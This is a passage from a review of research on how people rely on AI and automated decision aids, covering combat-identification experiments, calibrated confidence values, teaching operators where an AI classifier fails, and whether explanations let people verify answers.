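In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) tested two aids in a modified video game. They ran two experiments, each with 24 participants drawn from the employees and students working at a Canadian defense laboratory and from local universities. Participants guarded a checkpoint while figures walked past one at a time. They had to shoot only the enemies, who differed from friends in their uniforms, weapons and posture.

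In the first experiment, participants worked without an aid, with a query device on the rifle, and with a handheld map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. They shot more enemies and fewer friends with either aid than without one, and the two aids worked about equally well. But the query device never failed and there were no neutral people, so the target was always an enemy if the device's light stayed off. The experiment therefore left out the ambiguity that makes "unknown" difficult to interpret.

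The second experiment is more relevant to stated reliability. Participants first used the map with live positions, then with positions 10 seconds old. In the next round the positions were still 10 seconds old, but the researchers told participants about the delay. The last round used live positions again.

Participants shot significantly more friends in both rounds with a delayed map, and warning them about the delay made no measurable difference. The increase disappeared when live positions returned, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. The warned round always came after the unwarned one, so habits from the first may have carried over. The warning was also hard to use, because correcting for the delay meant remembering where each figure had been 10 seconds earlier and comparing that with the dots on the map. Ignoring the map would have been simpler, but participants apparently did not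 do that either.

### A confidence value for each case

Engineers can convert a learned classifier's highest class score into a confidence value for the case on the screen. The value is calibrated if it matches the results. For example, of all the answers to which the aid gives 80% confidence, 80% should be right:

P(correct | stated confidence = s) = s

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether people use these values. Seventy-two online workers judged from eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered first, then chose between their own answer and the AI's. In half of the conditions, they chose without seeing the AI's answer. Some workers also saw how many times out of 10 the AI was right on similar people, a figure the researchers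 had checked against real outcomes.

Workers who saw no confidence values chose the AI's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw the values chose it significantly more often when its confidence was above 80%, and apparently less often when it was below 60%. This was true even of workers who had to choose without seeing the AI's answer. Showing confidence values therefore improved the calibration of workers' trust, but not the accuracy of their final answers.

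Zhang and colleagues think this is because people and the AI found the same cases hard. The workers were right 65% of the time alone and the AI 75%, and the workers were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose an aid is 90% sure of its answer in 50 cases and 60% sure in another 50, and these values are calibrated:

| Strategy | Right when aid is sure | Right when aid is unsure | Total |
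|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the aid every time | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Use own judgment when the aid is unsure, and be right 56% of the time | 45 | 28 | 73 |
| Use own judgment when the aid is unsure, and be right 80% of the time | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Check when the aid is unsure, by a method that never fails | 45 | 50 | 95 |

The people in the middle two rows trust the aid in the same cases, but only one of them gains anything. A low confidence value is useful if the operator has something better to rely on. An air-defense crew with a flight plan and a working link to headquarters does, but a crew looking at the same radar measurements as the aid may not. Zhang and colleagues gave some workers one fact the AI lacked, the person's marital status, but this advantage was apparently too small to make a difference.

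In a follow-up, nine workers saw how much each fact had contributed to the AI's answer, but not a confidence value. These workers did not trust the AI more when its confidence was higher. The confidence value worked better than the explanation for deciding when to accept an answer.

### Soldiers with a live threat estimate

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested a similar idea with 36 active-duty US soldiers and analyzed data from 29 of them. In virtual reality, a figure walked toward the soldier from 50 or 75 meters away, and the soldier had to decide from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. On some trials, the camouflage blended the friendly and enemy patterns.

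A simulated aid drew a box around the figure. In two of the three conditions, it also showed an estimate from 0 (certainly friendly) to 100 (certainly enemy), as a bar or as a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

The researchers expected the estimates to reduce errors, and the dots to work best. They found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate. But the kind of error did seem to change. The table shows the estimated share of each answer that was wrong when the figure wore an unblended uniform:

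| Starting distance and display | "Enemy" answers wrong | "Friendly" answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near, box only | 10% | 34% |
| Near, bar | 10% | 27% |
| Near, dots | 5% | 28% |
| Far, box only | 18% | 38% |
| Far, bar | 39% | 39% |
| Far, dots | 33% | 37% |

With the box alone, soldiers were cautious about calling anyone an enemy and were usually right when they did. Gardony and colleagues attribute this to training meant to prevent friendly fire. When the figure started far away, the caution disappeared with both displays, and "enemy" answers were wrong about twice as often. The researchers conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they could not see well.

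These percentages are rough, with plausible ranges of 6% to 34% for the box and 20% to 47% for the dots, so the true increase could be much smaller. The researchers had added game elements to encourage quick decisions, and soldiers took 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 in an earlier version of the task. The soldiers may therefore have relied on the estimate while the figure was still far away and the estimate was at its worst. If so, a display that stayed blank until the estimate was good enough might have done less harm.

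### West Point cadets and the general public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a much larger comparison of military and civilian participants. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point completed an online survey with an aircraft identification task. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

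Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice trials, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. On most trials they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. A label described the adviser as either having had extensive testing and training on such images or still going through it.

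The main results come from the five easier trials, in which participants could check the advice against the picture:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easy trials where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easy trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

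Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to switch to wrong advice. The difference remains after adjusting for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes toward AI (third row). Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and suggest that military education may be the reason.

The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation. Most cadets could do the task, but the public scored 52%, hardly better than guessing between the two possible answers. People who can see the right answer have less reason to accept a wrong one, which seems to be why the best players in the blood-vessel study rejected wrong advice. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this, but five trials measure skill only crudely.

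The last row of the table almost certainly includes trials in which the cadet had the right answer from the start and so had no reason to switch. With two possible answers, anyone who rejects correct advice ends up wrong. If the row counted only such rejections, and the advice was correct in about half of the trials, as the design implies, the cadets would have been wrong in nearly nine out of ten of those trials. This is hard to believe of people who scored 77% in practice. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether cadets are also less prone to under-reliance.

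Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the label described a well-tested adviser and 4.6% when it described an untested one. Members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues take this to suggest that cadets respond to evidence of how much a system deserves trust. But they had decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so advisers labelled well-tested were no more accurate than those labelled untested. The cadets responded sensibly to what they were told, but they would presumably respond the same way to an out-of-date label.

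The comparison has other weaknesses. ChatGPT and similar tools became widespread between the two surveys, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. Cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited finished the survey. They were also students who had not yet commanded anyone, and wrong answers in the survey harmed nobody. The study gives reason to doubt that results from the general public apply unchanged to military operators, but it cannot show how a trained crew would behave when a missile symbol appeared on the screen.

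### What a number can replace

A calibrated confidence value can partly replace a mental model. The acceptance rule depends only on the probability that the advice is right, so an operator with a threshold of 80% can accept an answer at 85% and check one at 70% without knowing how the aid works. For a learned classifier with scattered errors, this value may be the best information available. The operator also avoids the dozens of rounds of trial and error that players of the assembly-line game needed.

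But operators can't tell from the number what to check. If they know only that the missile symbol is right 20% of the time, they have no reason to call the tower in particular. They would ask the tower whether a jet is due if they knew that landing jets with dead transponders can look like missiles.

A calibrated confidence value, like average accuracy, can also hide a group of cases in which the aid does badly. If an aid gives 90% confidence to 1,000 tracks and is right on 900, the value is perfectly calibrated, even if the aid is wrong on 43 of the 50 landing jets among those tracks. An operator who knew that the aid often misclassifies landing jets could correct for this, which is a good reason to teach failure patterns even when the screen shows a confidence value.

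Operators who repeatedly see a high reliability figure, such as 99%, may stop looking for the aid's errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more over-reliance errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Every such figure also comes from past cases. When the invented battery lost its IFF codes, the share of missile symbols that were correct fell from 20% to under 5%, but a screen displaying the old figure would still have shown 20%. A network's confidence values can become inaccurate in the same way under distribution shift, because engineers calibrated them on data from the old conditions. The soldier who moves from the checkpoint to the friendly base has a similar problem, since the device works as before but the mix of people has changed. Someone has to notice the move and work out a new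 figure for "unknown", because the old one could lead the soldier to shoot a friend.

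## Teaching operators when the aid fails

A soldier who knows how often "unknown" means an enemy still doesn't know which unknown figure is a friend. Trainers can try to help by teaching operators, before they use an aid, which kinds of case it gets wrong. Patriot crews have had some training of this sort since 2003, but there was no comparison group to show what it achieved. Experiments on other conventional automation suggest that such training can change how much people rely on an aid without helping them choose when to rely on it.

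*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which university students who saw an aid make mistakes came to distrust it, even if it was reliable. Telling them why the aid might err raised their trust and made them rely on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust. Such an explanation may make errors easier to forgive, but it does not help people detect new ones.

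Operators can also be taught something more specific, the situation in which the aid does badly. In *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, Masalonis (2003) had air traffic controllers look for aircraft on conflicting paths in a real-time simulation. Their automated tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "Free Flight", when some aircraft deviated from their flight plans. A controller who has learned this should check the tool more often in Free Flight but no more often in normal traffic, since checking it more in both would show only that the controller had become more suspicious of it in general.

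People who see an aid fail can learn to guard against only that kind of failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *The Effects of Automation Misses on Complacency and Automation Bias*, trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults for which the aid gave no alarm, while the others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later monitored the alarms more carefully and overlooked fewer unannounced faults, but they were just as likely as the others to act on a wrong diagnosis. An air-defense crew that had practiced only with missing symbols might likewise learn to look for objects the aid had dropped, but still believe the aid when it marked a friendly jet as a missile.

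### From a record of errors to a lesson

With a learned classifier, instructors first have to find out what to teach. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built software that finds the lessons and teaches them. Adapted to an air-defense network, the method would have five steps:

1. Engineers run the network on labeled tracks from outside its training data and record each error.
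2. Software sorts the tracks into groups and looks for groups in which the network does unusually badly.
3. A language model describes each group in a sentence.
4. Operators study the sentences, with examples and advice on what to do.
5. Instructors test the operators on new tracks.

To form the groups, the software of Mozannar and colleagues turns each case into an embedding and draws a boundary at a certain distance around a chosen point. It keeps a group only if the group is large enough, if the same advice suits most of its cases, and if following the advice would be better than what people already do:

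gain = errors with present habits − errors if people follow the advice

The invented network misclassifies 8 of the 100 tracks that descend to the runway. If operators now accept all its answers and are right 90% of the time on their own, the advice "ignore the network here" has a gain of −2, so the software would discard the lesson. If they are right 95% of the time on their own, the gain is 3. The software can also give the opposite advice, to use the AI's answer, for a group where people tend to overrule it wrongly.

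The language model reads only a short caption for each case and writes a description that should fit the cases inside the group and no others. The software then looks for counterexamples and prompts the model for a better description. One group consisted of photographs of empty highways at night. The first description left out that the highways were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After the software added a city street full of cars as a counterexample, the description mentioned clear roads.

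A caption for a radar track might give its speed, height, heading and IFF reply. If weak engine flicker causes the errors but the captions don't mention it, the description won't either, however many times it is rewritten.

The search can also turn up groups with high error rates by chance. Suppose a network errs at random on 2% of tracks, and software examines 1,000 groups of 20 tracks each. About seven of those groups will contain three or more errors, an error rate of at least 15%. Engineers can catch most of these by counting errors again on new tracks before anyone teaches the description to operators.

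### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two numbers for deciding whether a group is worth a lesson:

coverage = the aid's errors in the group / all of the aid's errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / correct answers in the group

Coverage limits how much the lesson can achieve, because even an operator who uses it perfectly has no warning of errors outside the group. The error ratio measures how strongly the pattern points to an error. If the ratio is r, the aid is right on 1/(1 + r) of the group, and overriding it improves accuracy only if the operator is right more often than that.

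The landing jets have a coverage of 8/20, or 40%, and an error ratio of 8/92, or about 0.09. Here they are beside some other patterns for the same network:

| Pattern | Tracks | Errors | Coverage | Error ratio | Operator must be right on more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any track | 1,000 | 20 | 100% | 0.02 | 98% |
| Descending to the runway | 100 | 8 | 40% | 0.09 | 92% |
| A narrower pattern with the same errors | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.67 | 60% |
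| One misclassified track | 1 | 1 | 5% | No limit | 0% |

The top row covers every error but is useless, because the operator learns from it only that the network sometimes errs. The bottom row identifies an error with certainty, but that exact track may never appear again. Good lessons fall between these extremes, and the narrower pattern is clearly the best of them if anyone can find it.

Stringham and colleagues used a minimum error ratio of 0.5, meaning the aid is wrong at least one time in three. They note that a lower ratio may justify a warning where errors are very harmful, as in medical diagnosis, and this is surely true of air defense too. Under their cutoff, however, the landing jets would not qualify for a lesson.

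### Lessons about planted errors

In the earlier work on teaching, researchers chose the aid's errors themselves, so they knew what people should have learned. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, first examined one of the best question-answering models of the time and found only a few small regions of error, so they built a simulated AI. It answered questions about Wikipedia passages on 11 topics, such as music, politics and soccer, and was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

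Fifty online workers studied nine teaching examples, each from a different topic. For each one, they answered the question, learned whether they and the AI had been right, saw two contrasting examples and a list of typical words from the topic, and wrote a lesson in their own words. They then faced 15 new questions. They could answer each one themselves or hand it to the AI, whose answer they could not see. Their lessons stayed on the screen throughout.

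Only 25 of the 50 participants drew the right lessons, such as that the AI is bad at soccer. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow, or about the wrong thing, such as the type of question, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer. The comparison group received no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding.

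| Group | All questions | Questions they answered | Questions they gave the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Taught, right lessons | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
| Taught, other lessons | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 |

People with the right lessons did better than those with the wrong ones, but this may be partly because careful people both write better lessons and answer more questions correctly. The scores in the last column are more troubling. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 questions, so someone who handed questions over at random would have scored about 47 on the ones they handed over. Someone who followed correct lessons should have scored close to 100. People with the right lessons scored 53, so the AI got nearly half of the questions they handed over wrong. They often did not follow the rule they had written, even though they could read it beside the question.

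An aid can spare people some of this work by recognizing the pattern for them. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, showed a warning next to each case that belonged to a weak group, for instance that the model was 20% accurate for cases of this type. They recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Some workers had no AI, some had its answers, and some had its answers and the warnings. The researchers wrote the AI's answers and told people it was 90% accurate. Each person judged 30 cases:

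| Cases | Number | AI's errors | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weak group | 5 | 3 | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| Second weak group | 5 | 4 | 50% | 4 |
| All others | 20 | 1 | 12.5% | 0.05 |

Two short warnings covered seven of the eight errors, and both error ratios were far above 0.5. Better patterns would be hard to find in a real network.

Even so, people who had the AI and the warnings were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without warnings in any of the tasks. They were significantly more accurate than people with no AI on the reviews and the birds. On the satellite images, people were already right about 90% of the time alone, and the AI made no significant difference with or without warnings.

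The warnings clearly helped people reject wrong answers for one group of birds, two species of woodpecker. People could tell these species apart fairly well without the AI. Those who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse, and adding the warnings reversed this effect.

The warnings did not help with the reviews in either weak group, even though a review is either real or fake, so when the AI is wrong the other answer must be right. Anyone who reversed the AI's answer whenever the warning gave its accuracy as below 50%, and accepted it otherwise, would have been right on 26 of the 30 reviews. The AI alone was right on 22, and the average participant on fewer. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Most people cannot tell a fake review by reading it, and few seem to have thought of choosing the other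 answer.

People did gain from the AI on the 20 ordinary cases. Cabrera and colleagues believe that setting the errors apart made the AI seem more reliable on these cases, so people with warnings relied on it more. This is plausible, but with the birds the warnings made no significant difference on these cases. The warnings also had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI.

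### Lessons about real models

Mozannar and colleagues tested their 2023 method on the errors of two real systems. One was a neural network that looked for traffic lights in road photographs, which the researchers blurred to make them hard for people. The other was GPT-3.5-turbo, a now-outdated language model, which answered multiple-choice exam questions.

Online workers went through one lesson per group, ten for the traffic lights and seven for the exam questions. In each, they judged an example with the AI's help and learned who had been right. They then read the description of the group and the advice, saw how accurate people and the AI were on it, and could browse other examples. Afterward they repeated the lessons they had gotten wrong. Some people also saw the advice on the screen during the test, and some saw it there without having had the lessons. The table shows the percentage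 of correct answers, with about 50 people in each test condition:

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| With lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| With lessons and advice on screen | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| With advice on screen only | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| With practice and feedback, no descriptions | 80.4 | Not tested |

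With the traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, which was just significant (p = 0.042). People also used the AI's answer more often, in 25.5% of cases instead of 16.5%. But because people and the AI were about equally accurate, following the AI more often at random would hardly have changed accuracy. The gain must have come from people choosing better when to follow the AI, or getting better at reading blurred photographs.

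The people in the bottom row practiced on cases that another method had picked and got feedback, but never read a description. They scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than having no lessons, but was only 2.2 points below the group with full lessons, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The study is decent evidence that some training helped with a real network's errors, but weak evidence that the descriptions were responsible for the improvement.

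People who had the advice on the screen as well as the lessons used the AI's answer in 66.5% of cases, but scored lower than people who had only the lessons. The on-screen advice seems much more likely to have made people rely on the AI more than to have helped them choose when to rely on it.

The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people already had enough information, since the language model gave a one-sentence reason for each answer and sometimes responded that it could not answer. The wide gap in ability between people and the model may matter more. Working alone, people answered only 52.8% of the questions correctly, so on average they would gain by overriding the model only in groups where it was wrong at least 47% of the time. That is an error ratio of about 0.9, well above the cutoff of 0.5.

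Everyone in these experiments, including people without lessons, saw a card with general facts about the AI. The traffic-light card listed the network's accuracy as 62% on images with one to four traffic lights and 86% on images with none. A person deciding whether an image contains a traffic light cannot tell which figure applies. The same fact would be more useful as a warning that the network often misses lights when there are only a few, so an answer of "no traffic light" should be checked. An instructor who tells a crew how accurate an aid is on friendly jets makes the same mistake, because the crew does not yet know that the jet is friendly.

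### Whether the patterns exist and software can find them

One possible reason the lessons had failed with the language model was that its errors formed no patterns. To test this, Stringham and colleagues took questions that people had already sorted by subject or skill and counted the model's errors in each category.

The models' errors did follow patterns. Among health questions, two subjects passed the cutoff of 0.5 and accounted for 36.7% of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors. In a set of 4,900 school math problems sorted by 49 skills, five passed and accounted for 37.6%. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, only one skill passed, and it accounted for 11.2% of the errors. The researchers excluded another skill as an outlier because accuracy on it was 0%, although a skill that a model always gets wrong is the best one to warn people about.

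Teachers and exam writers had made these categories for people, so the categories already had names. The counts show that some real errors fall into describable groups. They also suggest that a better model leaves less to describe, but a comparison of a few language models cannot establish this for radar-track classifiers.

The next test was whether software could find the patterns without seeing the categories. Another language model scored each known pattern by its best match among the generated descriptions, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its scores agreed closely with a person's. The simplest method worked best. It was to give GPT-4o all the questions the studied model had gotten wrong and ask what they had in common. This method's average scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the model and the subject, while the grouping software of Mozannar and colleagues never averaged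 more than 3.25. Stringham and colleagues judged that descriptions scoring 4 were generally good enough to teach, while those scoring 3 often left out something important and could mislead people.

Having fewer patterns to find did not make the task easier. The simplest method scored only 3 on GPT-4o's single pattern. The scoring also did not penalize a method for adding false patterns to the correct ones. Operators would have to learn the false patterns too, and would then doubt the aid when it was right.

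Mozannar and colleagues had seen a similar weakness in their own tests. They planted regions of good and bad performance in three sets of real images or questions and checked how well the software's groups matched them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the software scored 0.02, 0.07 and 0.17. It outscored the other methods on two of the three sets, but these scores suggest that it mostly failed to find the planted regions.

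### Predicting an error and correcting it

Stringham and colleagues also questioned judging the lessons by team accuracy, because a person may correctly predict that the language model will fail on a question and still not know the answer. So they repeated the exam-question study but asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question, which comes close to measuring their mental model of the AI directly.

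They first tried online workers, but trusted only two of six pilot participants to have understood the task. They then recruited 20 people they knew, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Participants judged 20 questions, studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment, and judged the same questions again in a new order. Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average gain was large and highly significant. The changes differed greatly by subject:

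| Questions | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary math | 60% | 92% |
| Matching no taught pattern | 0% | 63% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Nearly all the topics on which people improved were named in the lessons. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied a description to questions it did not fit. An operator who has learned that an aid fails on "landing jets" could similarly misapply that description to a missile approaching from the direction of the runway.

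The study had no comparison group, and people saw the same questions twice, so part of the gain may come from thinking about them again. The jump on questions that matched no lesson may mean that people learned to trust the model whenever no warning applied, as the lessons intended, or just that they became more willing to use it. The study did not measure whether anyone's answers improved. The earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, which had different participants, found that the lessons left team accuracy unchanged.

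Lessons may work better if they also cover what the person is good at. *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?* (Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn, 2025) compared plain AI recommendations, recommendations with a display of the AI's uncertainty, and the same display with guidance about the capabilities of both people and the AI. The uncertainty display alone improved neither team performance nor people's mental models. Adding the guidance made people significantly more likely to keep a right answer when the AI's was wrong, and it improved team performance to some extent. If people had merely followed the AI less, they would also have rejected more of its correct answers, so the improvement suggests that at least some of them got better at choosing when to follow it.

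This kind of guidance suits a classification aid. An operator who learns that the network confuses landing jets with missiles also needs to know whether operators can tell the two apart, and what information they would use. If the flight plan is enough to distinguish them, the lesson should include that.

### What a pattern leaves uncovered

A lesson about the landing jets doesn't cover the 12 errors scattered among the network's other 900 tracks. Instructors could teach more patterns, but each is likely to cover fewer errors than the last. The five math skills together covered 37.6% of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors, an average of about 7.5% each. Operators would also have to remember each added pattern, and may apply it to the wrong track.

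A pattern with a low error ratio can still help an operator decide what to check. Suppose a crew has time to check 100 of the 1,000 tracks with a method that never fails. If it picks them at random, it will find 2 of the 20 errors on average. A crew that has learned the pattern can check the 100 tracks that descend to the runway and find 8, four times as many.

After learning the runway pattern, the crew no longer checks anywhere else. All 12 scattered errors now get through, whereas random checks would have caught about one. If that error was a real missile shown as a friendly aircraft, learning the pattern could leave the crew worse off. A confidence value might flag some of the 12, and a call from a neighboring unit might reveal others. But if an instructor teaches only the runway pattern and never includes a scattered error in practice, the crew has no reason to expect one.

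## Time, expertise and the cost of checking an explanation

A crew that has learned a failure pattern still has to check the tracks that fit it, and every check takes time the crew may not have. An explanation on the screen could make checking faster. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations rarely help with a single decision in any other way.

### The verification argument

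Their argument has four steps:

1. A person and an AI do better together than either would alone only if the person can accept the AI's right answers and correct some of its wrong ones.
2. To do this, the person must be able to tell whether the answer on the screen is right, with less effort than working it out from scratch.
3. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer. This seldom settles whether the answer is right, because an AI can be wrong for a sensible-looking reason or right for a bad one.
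4. An explanation therefore helps to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

As evidence, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and each time people and the AI together beat both people alone and the AI alone. In the 24 where the explanation did not allow verification, the team beat both only three times, and in those three it also did so when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results. Both groups include results for explanations that gave written reasons.

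Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way through and draws the route. A person can trace the line in seconds, while solving the maze might take minutes. If the line crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but another may exist. So the check can confirm that the maze has a way through, but can't prove that it has none. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the AI has to name the closest. They predict that drawing the route to one exit would not help much, because the person would still have to find the other two routes and compare the lengths.

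A marked image region helps a person check an answer if the answer is visible inside it. A box around a broken rib shows a doctor where to look for the break, but a map that marks the straw of an umbrella doesn't show whether a classifier was right to label it "broom". Fok and Weld make the same point about marked text. A marked sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can confirm where Albert Einstein was born, but marked praise from a film review can't confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

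An aid might classify a radar track as a missile and mark the speed, the descent and the missing IFF reply as reasons. Confirming all three doesn't verify the classification, since a landing jet with a silent transponder would have them too. A flight plan would be more useful, and a display could fetch it automatically. That would make the classification quicker to check, but it wouldn't explain anything about the network. A matching plan would be good evidence of a jet, though a missing plan would be only weak evidence of a missile.

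The argument is a little too strong if "verify" means proving the answer right or wrong. In the experiment by Chen, Liao and colleagues, people who saw that the AI had misjudged both of the most similar cases were right to doubt its answer, even though they had not verified it. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can expose a serious flaw in this way, but they think this rarely happens.

### What a check costs and what it earns

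In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) used mazes to test when people bother to check. They suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against what a right answer is worth to them. Across five studies, 731 online workers decided which of four exits a maze led to, usually with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. The first four studies measured how often people accepted its wrong suggestions.

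The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 cells. Some people saw only the exit the AI suggested. Others also saw its route, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of moves. In a separate study of 114 people, each correct answer on a large maze earned 1 cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

The table gives estimated differences in over-reliance, in the units of the study's statistical model, not percentage points. A positive number means more over-reliance in the condition named before "against". If the range includes zero, the study did not establish a difference.

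| Comparison | Mazes | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route, against highlighted route | Small | 0.2 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| No route, against highlighted route | Medium | 0.9 | −0.3 to 2.1 |
| No route, against highlighted route | Large | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| Written route, against highlighted route | Medium | 1.6 | 0.6 to 2.8 |
| Written route, against highlighted route | Large | 1.6 | 0.7 to 2.6 |
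| Bonus of 1 cent, against 50 cents | Large | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.5 |

The highlighted route clearly helped only on the large mazes, where finding the exit without it was hard. The written route gave the same information, but people had to follow it move by move, and it did not reduce over-reliance compared with showing no route. A complete and accurate explanation can therefore fail to help because it takes too long to follow.

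In a small exploratory study, the display turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. In the last study, 76 people could give up part of their pay to see the AI's route. They valued a highlighted route about 17 credits (out of 100) more on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 credits more than a written route.

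These results depend on how the researchers drew the routes, with every wrong answer accompanied by a route through a wall. Real explanations usually lack such a clear sign of error. A neural network's saliency map has no equivalent of the crossed wall, and in the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, the maps for false alarms looked about as plausible as the maps for correct reports.

The effect of the bonus fits a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the aid is right, V the value of catching an error and c the cost of a check that never fails:

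check when (1 − p)V > c

In the bonus study, the AI was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes, so a check was worth 0.25 cents on average at the low rate and 12.5 cents at the high one.

For an air-defense crew, c includes the danger of waiting, which exists only if the missile is real. Take the invented rule-based aid again, whose missile symbol was right 1 time in 37 on the approach path and 9 times in 13 elsewhere. Suppose the crew will fire unless it checks, that losing the battery is as bad as shooting down a friendly jet, and that half of all real missiles get through while the crew is checking. Counting either loss as 1, the averages are:

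| Position of the track | Harm prevented by checking | Harm risked by checking |
|---|---|---|
| On the approach path | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Elsewhere | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The crew should check on the approach path but not elsewhere. If a faster check let through only one missile in ten, the risk elsewhere would drop to 0.07, and the crew should check there too.

Higher stakes do not guarantee better checking, however. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer over their decisions but accepted more wrong advice. The increase in wrong advice accepted was only a trend, and it conflicts with the result for cash bonuses. One possible reason is that extra time helps only if people have something to check the answer against.

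### What explanations might teach over time

Fok and Weld restrict their claim to single decisions. They concede that explanations that accurately reflect an AI's reasoning may, over time, help people understand what it can do. This matters for air defense, where an operator may use the same aid for months.

They also give an example of such knowledge that involves no explanation. A camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but can be wrong in snow, so experienced photographers often override it there. Because they know when the camera errs, they don't have to verify each setting. People learned something similar about a network from the saliency maps that marked the snow in the husky experiment, although people can learn from such maps only if there is a visible pattern to learn.

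The maze studies took about 20 minutes each, far too short to show what an operator would pick up in months of use.

### What people do when time is short

The crew that shot down the Tornado had at most about a minute to decide. In experiments with time limits, people checked less, relied more on the aid or just worked faster, depending on the task and when the advice appeared.

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) measured checking directly. In the study, 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags by moving a small window over a grayed-out picture. Each had either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether the bag contained a weapon.

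People with 5 seconds were right on 83.7% of bags, compared with 90.4% for those with 10 seconds. The group with less time searched less of the images without a weapon and missed more weapons. The aid also led people to stop searching safe bags sooner, but time pressure did not make them depend on it more. People were slightly more accurate without the aid (88.3%) than with it (86.3%), so it made sense to be cautious about relying on it.

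The researchers put 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. With 10 seconds, people found weapons equally well everywhere, but with 5 seconds they were 4.8 percentage points more accurate in that quarter than elsewhere. A hurried crew that has been taught where its aid usually errs may likewise overlook errors elsewhere.

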